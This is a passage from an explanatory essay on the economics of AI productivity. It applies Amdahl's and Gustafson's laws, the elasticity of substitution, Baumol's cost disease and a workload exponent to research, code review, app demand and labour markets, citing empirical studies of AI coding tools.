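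The 70.3 at σ = 2 has a different cause from Gustafson's 70.3. In his programs, the slow part took the same time as before while the fast part grew. At σ = 2, programs are so cheap that people get only about a seventieth as many haircuts as before, and almost everyone writes programs.

### When people cannot change jobs

Now suppose that nobody can change jobs. The economy makes 30 haircuts and 7,000 programs whatever σ is, and σ determines how much the extra programs are worth. For people to want N times as many programs per haircut, the relative price of programs has to fall by a factor of N^(1/σ). The formula becomes

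output per worker = (s + pN^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 there is no gain, because extra programs are useless without more haircuts to go with them. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 3.26. At σ = 1 it is 25.1, the same as if people could move freely between jobs, because spending shares don't change and nobody has a reason to move. At σ = 2 it is 53.3, less than the 70.3 that people could reach by moving into programming. If haircuts and programs were perfect replacements for each other, output would rise from 100 interchangeable units to 7,030, a gain of 70.3.

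Amdahl's formula therefore fits both an economy in which products come in fixed proportions and workers move freely, and one in which the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and workers do not move. It is usually read as describing the first, where all the time freed by the fast steps goes into the slow ones. That happens automatically in a computer but not in a labour market.

When σ is below 1, letting people move multiplies the ceiling by 1/s, which is the ceiling in Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 3.33 if people can't move and 3.33 × 3.33, or 11.1, if they can.

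Pay also depends on whether people can change occupations. At σ = 0.5, if no one can, programs become 10,000 times cheaper relative to haircuts. Each programmer's real income falls by 89%, and each hairdresser's rises more than tenfold. Free movement between the occupations would multiply everyone's real income by 7.3.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) gives reasons to expect something in between. Fan placed 306 American occupations on a map of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills and estimated how readily workers move between them. Workers move less readily between occupations that are further apart. AI and earlier automation affect clusters of neighbouring occupations, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily take are often affected too. An accountant can become a financial analyst fairly easily, for example, but that helps little if AI speeds up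 both jobs. Fan finds that few workers change occupation and that wage gaps widen considerably.

Some low estimates of AI's effect depend on the assumption that labour and capital don't move between tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive tasks, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, output rises by 19% (they give 18%). Their calculation holds the labour and capital in all other tasks fixed. If the labour and capital previously used for cognitive tasks moved to the remaining ones, output would rise by 78%. With σ = 0.5, the figures are 50% without movement and 125% with it. The smaller figures are more plausible for the first few years, and the larger ones for an economy that has had time to adjust.

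### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described how prices change when some industries keep getting more productive and others do not, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did in Beethoven's day, but their pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or fewer people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

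Slow work becomes more expensive relative to fast work whatever σ is, but its share of spending rises only if σ is below 1. In the running example with free movement, haircuts start at 30% of spending. Their share rises to 81% at σ = 0.5, stays at 30% at σ = 1, and falls to 0.4% at σ = 2. The word "disease" is a little misleading, because people at σ = 0.5 are much better off, with 2.7 times as many haircuts as before and 27 times as many programs.

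Hulten's theorem ignores these shifts in spending shares. The second-order correction that Baqaee and Farhi published in 2019 adds a term for how fast the shares move. In an economy with two kinds of work and free movement, it reads

ln(output per worker) ≈ p ln N + ½(σ − 1)sp(ln N)²

The first term on the right is Hulten's, and the second is a correction. The correction is negative when σ is below 1, because the fast sector's share shrinks as the sector improves, and positive when σ is above 1. If programming becomes twice as fast and σ is 0, Hulten's term alone gives an output of 1.62. With the correction it gives 1.54, which matches Amdahl's formula to two decimals.

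The correction is accurate only for moderate changes. At N = 100 and σ = 2 it gives 233 instead of 70.3, because it assumes the fast sector's share keeps rising at its initial rate, even past 100%. For an economy with many industries that supply one another, Baqaee and Farhi's general version uses the change in each industry's sales relative to GDP. This version also explains the asymmetry in their example of electricity and Walmart. When σ is low, a shortage raises an industry's share of spending, so each further loss reduces GDP more than the last.

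### Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research

Benjamin Jones applies the same mathematics to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He models how much faster a laboratory, a firm or a whole field could make progress on a given budget. The goal can be as narrow as finding a drug for one cancer or as broad as raising a country's productivity.

The answer depends on the share of research tasks that machines do (γ), the average productivity of machines at those tasks (M), and the strength of bottlenecks, which Jones measures with a parameter θ. This parameter is σ in another form, since σ = 1/(1 − θ). A θ of −1 means that σ is 0.5, and σ approaches 0 as θ falls without limit.

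If the laboratory divides its budget between people and machines in the best possible way, its measure of success Z grows at the rate

growth rate = ζZ^(φ−1)D / [γ(µ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = 1 − σ

Here D is the budget, µ is the price of machine inputs, w is a researcher's wage and H is a researcher's productivity. A unit of work therefore costs µ/M when a machine does it and w/H when a person does it. The expression in the denominator averages these two costs into an overall price of research. ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder.

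Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research and θ were −1, progress would speed up by a factor of (2/3)^−2, or 2.25. AI cannot replace all non-labour inputs, because these include buildings, chemicals and telescopes. If it can replace half of them, the factor is 1.44.

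These ceilings are the squares of Amdahl's, which would be 1.5 and 1.2. The formula for free movement gives the same result, since its ceiling, s^(−1/(1−σ)), equals 1/s² when σ = 0.5. Jones links Amdahl's law to θ = −1 because the law takes a harmonic mean of speeds. That link holds if every task keeps its original budget, but in his model the money saved on fast tasks goes to slow ones, which squares the ceiling.

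Squaring makes a large difference once AI takes over most of the work. In Boaz Barak's simplified version of the model, the limit is 1/ρ if people keep a fraction ρ of their old tasks, so it is tenfold when ρ is 10%. That is correct for σ = 0. If θ = −1 and people can move their time to the remaining tasks, the limit is 1/ρ², or 100. Jones also counts laboratories' existing spending on machines, which reduces labour's starting share to two-thirds. His limit is therefore (2ρ/3)^−2, or 225 if AI takes over 90% of human tasks and 4 if it takes over 25%.

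Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, since the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. With θ = −1, even infinitely productive AI could achieve that speedup only by taking over at least 53% of human research tasks. In his main example, machines already do half of all research tasks. If AI takes over 60% of the human ones, the average productivity of machines has to rise about a hundredfold. If it takes over 80%, a tenfold rise is enough. Jones concludes that even millions of AIs in what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not make progress ten times faster if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

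The value θ = −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. Their estimates come from differences between the people on a team, so applying them to machines is a considerable extrapolation. Jones supports the extrapolation with examples. Computers have vastly improved some key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but that is one step in designing a drug, and the other steps still take as long. These examples suggest that σ is below 1, but they don't show whether it is 0.3 or 0.5. If it is 0.3, the limit falls from 225 to 48.

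The initial jump in progress also tends to fade. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for both the whole economy and computer chips, so each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. But he points out that AI could matter without being transformative. Raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years.

Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks limit progress within each field and slow fields limit growth in the whole economy. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 2% to 20% a year in industries that make up half of spending, and leaves the other half at 2%. The whole economy grows at 11% at first. If σ between the two halves is 0.5, spending then shifts towards the slow half through Baumol's mechanism, and growth falls to about 4.6% after twenty years. Transformative growth would require AI to speed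 up research in most fields, including those that depend on slow experiments.

### Estimates of σ

The formulas need σ between the work that AI speeds up and the work it doesn't. Most published estimates of σ are for capital and labour instead, and even those are hard to make.

*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that in the American private sector from 1987 to 2021, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7% a year, while wages rose by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. If firms were only responding to prices, σ would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. But technology was changing too, and the same figures are consistent with σ = 0.5 if technical change raised the productivity of labour 2.5 percentage points a year faster than that of capital. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed in 1978 that data on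 prices and quantities alone cannot separate firms' response to prices from the effect of technical change, so every estimate of σ needs some further assumption.

Young assumes that random shocks to the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs, such as materials and energy, are unrelated to one another. He calls this assumption "heroic" and tests how much it matters. Using data from 61 industries, he looks for the elasticity of substitution (σ) that best reproduces how inputs and productivity move together, and finds about 0.5 between capital and labour. His data are much less clear about how easily purchased inputs can replace capital and labour. This elasticity is 0 in the best-fitting version of his model and about 2.5 in a close second.

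*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, pools 3,186 existing estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Correcting for the tendency of journals and authors to favour some results lowers the average to about 0.5, according to Young. Gechert and colleagues arrive at 0.3 after also correcting for studies that compare countries and studies that leave out firms' decisions about capital. Young also cites Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, who reviewed 2,419 estimates for the United States alone and consider values from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible.

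The answer may also depend on which price changes. In *The Factor Bias of External Inputs*, Ruzic found from American data for 1963 to 2016 that the ratio of capital to labour responds 40 to 80% more strongly to the price of labour than to the price of capital. With a single σ, the two responses would be equal. He attributes the difference to purchased materials, outside services and imports, which replace labour more than they replace capital.

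Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates for capital and labour as an upper limit for σ between tasks, because a firm can hand more tasks to machines when wages rise. This makes capital look like a better replacement for labour than one task is for another. Their choice of σ = 0.3 is a judgement, and their January slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) still used 0.5.

Spending shares also give evidence about σ. If a product keeps getting cheaper and its share of spending falls, σ is probably below 1. Jones and Tonetti apply this test to computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. It fell even though computers took on new tasks during those years, which should have raised their share.

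The same test gives the opposite result for the late 1990s, when the share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. Steindel's figures for the decade to 1995 also imply that business spending on computers grew by nearly 8% a year while computer prices fell. σ may have been above 1 while firms were finding their first uses for cheap computers, then fallen below 1 later. Or it may have been low throughout, and new uses temporarily outweighed its effect. The shares alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the data date from 2024, so they include little spending on AI.

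Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology could cause runaway growth and concluded that the answer depends mainly on how well information can replace other inputs. One of his simulations assumes an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1.25 between labour and information capital, a constant workforce, and technical progress that makes capital 10% more productive each year. Capital's share of income rises and growth keeps accelerating, even though the rate of technical progress stays constant.

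If the economy were on such a path, productivity growth should be speeding up and the share of income going to capital should be rising towards 100%. Nordhaus derived six such predictions. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the best estimates for four of them had the opposite sign to the one predicted. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he concluded that runaway growth would not come before 2100. The tests are better evidence about the past than about that date, because Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before the AI systems now in use existed, and a σ estimated for spreadsheets and databases may not hold for machines that can do a whole job.

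### The case for a higher σ

Capital and labour may replace each other more easily in a whole economy than in any single firm. Oberfield and Raval cite Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 result that the economy as a whole can have a σ of 1 even if every firm uses capital and labour in fixed proportions (a σ of 0). When wages rise, firms that rely heavily on labour shrink or close and firms that rely on machines grow, so the economy's mix of inputs changes even though no firm's does. This takes time, which is one reason to expect a higher σ over decades than over a few years. Jones and Tonetti report that Oberfield and Raval's own estimates of the aggregate σ are between 0.5 and 0.7, so in practice the effect has not been strong enough to bring σ up to 1.

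The value of σ also depends on the type of capital. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* separates information technology and intellectual property, which includes software, from traditional capital such as buildings and machinery. In a panel of European countries, it finds that σ between labour and the first group is above 1, while σ between labour and traditional capital is below 1. AI has more in common with the first group, so this is probably the best evidence against using a σ of 0.3 or 0.5 for AI, although, like all the other estimates, it comes from earlier technology.

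Consumers can also substitute more freely than producers. A hospital can't replace nurses with more accounting, but a family can spend less on restaurants and more on games if games become cheap and good enough. Jones and Tonetti's low σ applies to tasks within production, where leaving out one task can spoil the product. The σ between finished goods could be higher. How much consumers can substitute depends on what they want most, and a family can't easily replace medical care or housing with anything AI makes cheaper.

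Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that σ is far above 1 between work people can do remotely and all other work, which would give AI a very large effect on output. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, also disputes how much slow tasks hold back the rest. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, well above Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects to relying on past data at all. Economists calibrate their models on the last 40 years or more, and he doubts that the parameters they treat as fixed will stay fixed as AI improves. He also notes that in these models, machines either replace a worker at a task or have no effect on the task. If AI also makes people better at the slow tasks, those tasks will speed up somewhat.

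A high σ today might not last, however. Baqaee and Farhi point out that most macroeconomic models describe a whole economy with a single production function, usually one with a constant σ. Gosselin (2026) estimated how easily American industries can replace one purchased input with another, and found that σ differs substantially between them. He also found that assuming the same σ for every industry gives an estimate lower than the typical industry's σ.

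Those differences matter most when the speedup is large. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* argues that as AI's output grows, the industries where it replaces other work poorly become the bottleneck, and the economy behaves as if σ had fallen. For example, suppose people always buy two products in fixed proportions and spend half their money on each. Both take 30% slow work and 70% fast work, with σ = 2 within the first product and σ = 0 within the second. For small improvements, this economy behaves as if σ were 1 throughout, so an economist who measured σ early on would predict that making the fast work 100 times faster raises output 25-fold. Output would actually rise 6.2-fold, because the first product becomes almost free and people spend nearly all their money on the second. Output could never rise more than 6.7-fold, however fast the fast work became.

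## Whether human work grows with the workload

Gustafson's reply to Amdahl depends on the slow work staying the same size while the job grows, as loading a program did at Sandia. It doesn't require one product to replace another. Some human work also stays the same size, such as designing a loan application form, which a bank does once however many people apply. But a loan officer who reads every application has ten times as much to read when ten times as many people apply. If AI helps people fill in the form faster, the officer's backlog grows.

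### The workload exponent

When the workload grows by a factor of k, let the slow work grow by a factor of k^α. The workload exponent α is 0 for work done once, such as designing the form, and 1 for work repeated for each unit, such as reading each application. At α = 0.5 the slow work grows with the square root of the workload, so 100 times as many applications take ten times as much reading. That could happen if the officers read a smaller fraction of the applications as the number rose.

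The slow work used to take a share s of everyone's time and now takes s·k^α. The fast work used to take p. There is now k times as much of it and it goes N times faster, so it takes p·k/N. If people work the same hours as before, the two add up to one:

s·k^α + p·k/N = 1

Solving for k gives how many times more work people finish in the same hours. At α = 1, the solution is Amdahl's formula, and k is 3.26 in the running example. At α = 0, k is 100. Gustafson's formula gives 70.3 for the same case because it also counts the slow work, which has not grown. At α = 0.5, the equation is a quadratic in √k, and k is 9.7.

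| α | Workload finished in the same time (k) | Slow work, out of every 100 hours | Ceiling on k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 76.7 | 46.3 | about 169,000 |
| 0.25 | 37.1 | 74.0 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 93.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 96.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 97.7 | 3.33 |

As N grows without limit, the second term of the equation vanishes and k approaches s^(−1/α). Any α above 0 therefore brings back a ceiling on k, although at α = 0.1 the ceiling is too high to matter. α can also exceed 1. If an officer had to compare every application with every other one to catch fraud, the slow work would grow with the square of the workload (α = 2), and k would be only 1.81.

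These ceilings match those for the elasticity of substitution (σ), with α in place of 1 − σ. When programs get cheap and σ is 0.5, people choose fewer haircuts per program, and the hours spent on haircuts eventually grow with the square root of total output. So if the data show slow work growing more slowly than output, either the work needs little extra human time as it grows, or customers have switched to things that need less human time.

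A single exponent is a simplification, and it can mislead when the workload grows a lot, because per-unit work that is barely noticeable today can later set the limit. Suppose that 29 of the 30 slow hours are one-off work and the other hour grows in proportion to the workload. For small increases in workload, α is about 1/30, which would put the ceiling on k in the quadrillions if it held. But the per-unit work takes more time as the workload grows, until it fills all the time left over from the one-off work. With N = 100, k is about 42, and it can never exceed 71, however large N is.

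### Code review as a test case

Software is a good place to estimate α because AI has made writing code much faster and programmers' tools record most of the other steps. A programmer saves changes in small batches called commits and bundles them into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared program. In code review, a colleague reads the pull request and either approves it or asks for changes. If a person reviews every pull request, α for code review is about 1.

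Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied what happens to this process when a firm adopts AI. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, and cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, entries in project-management systems and calendar meetings.

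Firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after it adopted with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This comparison works only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI. Chen and Stratton argue this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

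AI assistants, which suggest code as the programmer types or when asked, raised lines added by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, though only the increase in commits was statistically significant. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision, raised lines added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Finished work did not keep up. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues, which are pieces of work that end when the code goes into use, and resolved epics, which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted AI, but not by enough to distinguish from no change. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Firms might have been taking on bigger issues, which a simple count would miss, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted length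 did not change. They also found no clear change in employment. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff after it adopted agents, and of more than 13.8% in its engineers.

For agents, Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. Reviews took longer, a larger share of updates needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. If each update took more of a reviewer's effort than before, total review work grew faster than the number of updates, and α was above 1. The extra comments and revisions are better evidence for this than the longer reviews, since a review can take longer because it waits in a queue. Their model allows AI to change the quality of the code as well as the quantity. If lower quality slowed the reviewers down, better AI could bring α back to 1, but higher quality alone would not take α below 1.

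A separate study found much larger gains in coding and a similar shortfall at the end. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It is the study behind MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from September 2026. So many people now use AI privately that current non-users make a poor comparison group, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. These are their estimates for developers who use all three generations of tools (code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone):

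| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The coding gains are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because Demirer and colleagues follow individuals who chose to use the tools, while Chen and Stratton average over whole firms, including staff who hardly used them. People may also take up a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would inflate the measured gain. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro showed no lasting rise in commits, and those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a rise of 23%. The rise was 109% for AI agents that work alongside the programmer, so busy spells can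 explain only a small part of it.

Demirer and colleagues also fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimated it from code completion, because that tool affects only the first stage. Code completion led developers to produce 3.3 times as many lines of code and 10% more releases. The fitted model gives a 9% rise in releases, which would reach only 9.4% with an infinite amount of code. The model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, which they call a significant simplification, since developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Agents have also done better than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, such as by opening pull requests themselves.

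People in the industry describe the same shift. In a June 2026 talk reported by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Anthropic's Fiona Fung said that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more. Fung, a director of engineering for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks. Volunteers have the problem too. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects, which accept code from anyone, say they are getting more poor AI-written submissions, which take up their core developers' time. The economist Alex Imas adds in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that tasks without AI help may even take longer if a firm hasn't adapted how it works to what AI produces.

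### The novelty bottleneck

Jacky Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* presents a model of why human work might stay proportional to the workload even as AI improves. The model treats a task as a long series of decisions. Some fraction of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the agent's output, correct its mistakes and divide the task into pieces that an agent can handle. The effort each of these four activities takes is proportional to the number of decisions, so the total effort is too, and α is 1.

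Human checking grows in proportion to the length of a task because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the chance is 0.6%. To have at least an 80% chance that the work between checks is free of errors, a person has to check the 95% agent every four steps and the 99% agent every 22. The better agent needs far fewer checks, but with either agent, a task twice as long needs twice as many.

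Liang concludes that better agents reduce the human work per decision but not the exponent at which total human work grows with the workload. In a simulation with 30% novel decisions, a more capable agent cut human work per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, and the exponent stayed at 1.00. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the model, so it checks the algebra but isn't evidence about real offices. Liang acknowledges that proportional growth is already built into those assumptions.

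The bolder claim is that nothing lies between α = 1 and human effort that doesn't grow at all. Liang's argument is that as long as any of the four kinds of work takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, however small, that part eventually dominates, as the single hour did in the example with 29 one-off hours. Only if all four fall to zero does human effort stop growing. Liang also calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong, and names several ways in which it could fail:

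- One decision can settle many others. An architect who chooses a standard window doesn't have to choose again for every room.
- Software can sometimes check the output, as it does with code that comes with good tests or with mathematical proofs. This removes most of the checking but not the work of deciding what to ask for.
- An agent might learn during the task. If the fraction of novel decisions falls in proportion to the number already made, the work of specifying them grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Going from a thousand decisions to a million would then merely double it.

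The model seems not to apply at all to a goal that takes only one sentence to state. Someone could give an agent $10,000, tell it to build an app that earns $100,000 a year, and check the revenue to see if it succeeded. Liang replies that most people have preferences they discover only when they see the result. They may not want an app that is barely legal, or one that collapses after six months, and they have to specify each of these preferences too. This reply is convincing for an app with the owner's name on it, but less so for protein structures or chip layouts, where Liang agrees that a person can state the whole goal in advance and a machine can check the answer.

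Coordination between people could push α above 1. If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs grows with the square of the team size, so a firm that hired in proportion to its workload would have an α of 2 for coordination work. In Liang's model, firms avoid this by keeping teams small. The team size that finishes soonest grows only with the square root of the task size, so coordination work grows in proportion to the task (α = 1). Better agents make the fastest team smaller still, because each person produces more work that the others have to coordinate with. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team shrinks from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that multiply each person's output by ten.

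### Whether AI review would lower the exponent

If reading is the bottleneck, a firm can have AI do some of it. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, GitHub's AI reviewer has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and more than one in five reviews on the site involve an agent.

Giving AI a fixed share of the reviewing lowers s but leaves α unchanged. Suppose that all 30 slow hours are review, and AI takes over 80% of them at 100 times the speed. People still read one document in five, so their work remains proportional to the workload and α is still 1, but s falls from 0.3 to 0.06. The workload can now grow 14.4-fold, with a ceiling of 16.7. To lower α, the firm has to keep reducing the fraction that people read as the workload grows. For α = 0.5, that fraction has to fall to a tenth of its old value by the time the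 workload has grown 100-fold.

Sampling can keep human work from growing much with the workload. The number of documents an inspector must read to estimate an error rate depends on how precise the estimate has to be, and hardly at all on how many documents there are. If the firm only needs to know that its average quality is acceptable, α can be close to 0. But a sample reveals only the errors it contains. That is acceptable for a bank if the errors are a few badly worded letters among a million. A hospital has to check every prescription in some way, because it can't accept even a few fatal errors.

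He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a medium-sized software company that shifted heavily towards AI review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

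The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The number of pull requests with a human review therefore grew by a factor of 3.1 × 0.68/0.89, or about 2.4. Since 3.1^0.76 is about 2.4, a rough estimate of α is 0.76.

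Many of those reviews were brief. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number of pull requests with such comments grew only 1.7-fold, and α for this more careful review was about 0.45. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half of all pull requests, so they grew about as fast as the workload. With s = 0.3, the ceiling on k is 4.9 at α = 0.76 and about 14 at α = 0.45, compared with 3.33 at α = 1.

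Both values are based on the number of reviews rather than hours, and reflect how much reviewing the company did, which may be less than the code needed. He and colleagues looked for signs of trouble and found few. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss service failures, undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. If people later have to go back to the unread code, the reviewing was only postponed, and the true α is closer to 1.

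In Demirer and colleagues' model, a person has to spend 1/φ units of effort reviewing each unit of AI output, where φ is the quality of the AI. As φ rises, review takes less time per unit but stays proportional to output. AI can take over review completely only when φ is infinite, and the step then counts as fast work.

### What limits the workload

Even if α is 0, the workload has to grow for Gustafson's figure to apply, and something other than human time may stop it growing. Computer scientists met this problem soon after the Sandia prize. In 1990 Xian-He Sun and Lionel Ni proposed a law for problems whose size depends on the computer's memory. Let G(N) be how many times larger the parallel part of the job can get when N processors bring N times as much memory. Then

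speedup = (s + p·G(N)) / (s + p·G(N)/N)

If G(N) = 1, the job can't grow and the formula is Amdahl's. If G(N) = N, the formula gives Gustafson's scaled speedup, with s and p as shares of the original job. G(N) can also take other values. For example, multiplying two large square tables of numbers with n rows takes memory proportional to n² and arithmetic proportional to n³, so a hundred times as much memory allows ten times as many rows and 1,000 times as much arithmetic. In the running example, this larger job would take 7.3 times as long as the original. A user who can't wait that long has to choose a smaller problem and leave some of the memory empty.

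When memory runs out first, the machine finishes early and sits idle. For a firm, the equivalent limit is customer demand. If AI would let the firm do 100 times as much of the fast work but customers want only ten times as much, then G is 10 and the firm has 63 of its original 100 hours to spare. Customers may stop buying because they have enough of the product, no money left, or no time to use it.

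App store data suggest that users' time and attention are already scarce for some software. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. Yet the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

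Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people just don't find them, but use has not grown in proportion to the 100,000 new apps a month. Their data leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where demand may be stronger. Three months is also a short time for users to find an unknown app.

People who expect demand to grow usually cite the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but this made steam power so much cheaper that people used far more of it. By the same reasoning, an industry may employ more people after a machine takes over part of their work.

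Whether human work grows with the workload depends on the price elasticity of demand (ε), the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the labour needed to make a product falls by a factor of 3.26 and the price falls by the same factor. Sales then grow by a factor of 3.26^ε, and total hours of work change by a factor of 3.26^(ε−1). At ε = 1, hours stay the same. At ε = 1.5, customers buy 5.9 times as much and total hours rise by 81%. At ε = 0.5, they buy only 1.8 times as much and hours fall by 45%.

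TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that human work in software has grown with the workload for decades. Better tools led to lower prices, higher quality and many new products, and the number of developers rose. This record is longer than the one from app stores, but most of it predates AI that could write whole programs.

The Jevons paradox doesn't raise Amdahl's ceiling. In the example with ε = 1.5, each hour of work still produces only 3.26 times as much as before, and the rest of the growth comes from extra hours. A single industry can get those hours by hiring people from other industries, but the whole economy can get them only if people work more in total. The paradox therefore helps predict where people will work, while output per worker still depends on s and α.

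### Amodei's remaining 10%

Anthropic's Dario Amodei combined the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law at a financial industry event on 5 May 2026. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them ten times as productive (Nick Lichtenberg, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Fortune, 2026). A year earlier, he had been warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs.

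The factor of ten is Amdahl's ceiling for s = 0.1, which holds only if the remaining work grows in proportion to output. A lawyer who used to spend one hour in ten advising clients now spends all ten hours on it and serves ten times as many clients, provided each client needs as much advice as before. A lower α raises the ceiling. At α = 0.5, the lawyer could serve up to 100 times as many clients, because advising them would take only ten times as long in total.

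But this requires ten times as many clients. If lawyers' pay is the whole cost of legal advice, the price falls by 90%, and an ε of 1 is enough to bring them in. Often pay is only part of the cost. If it is half, and the rest is offices, insurance and court fees, cutting the labour by 90% lowers the price by only 45%. For that to attract ten times as many clients, ε would have to be about 3.9, even if the AI were free and the firm passed on all its savings. The smaller labour's share of the price, the less likely it is that Amodei's 10% will keep everyone now in the job fully occupied.

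The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, asks when the remaining work turns into a better job and when the job just shrinks. He agrees that demand matters, since lawyers with 90% of their work automated might have less to do, and firms would then need fewer of them. But he adds that work can expand without new customers, because people can use the time they save to do the remaining tasks better. A radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans can spend longer on difficult diagnoses, and a manager who no longer arranges meetings can prepare more carefully for a negotiation. Gans and Avi Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It matters most where one weak step spoils the whole result, because extra care at the bottleneck is then worth a lot.

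The focus mechanism also makes productivity harder to measure. If a lawyer keeps the same number of clients but gives each ten times as much attention, a count of cases shows no gain. This could explain some of the missing output in studies of software. Chen and Stratton's check on the predicted length of issues would detect a shift to bigger issues, but not more care taken on the same issues.

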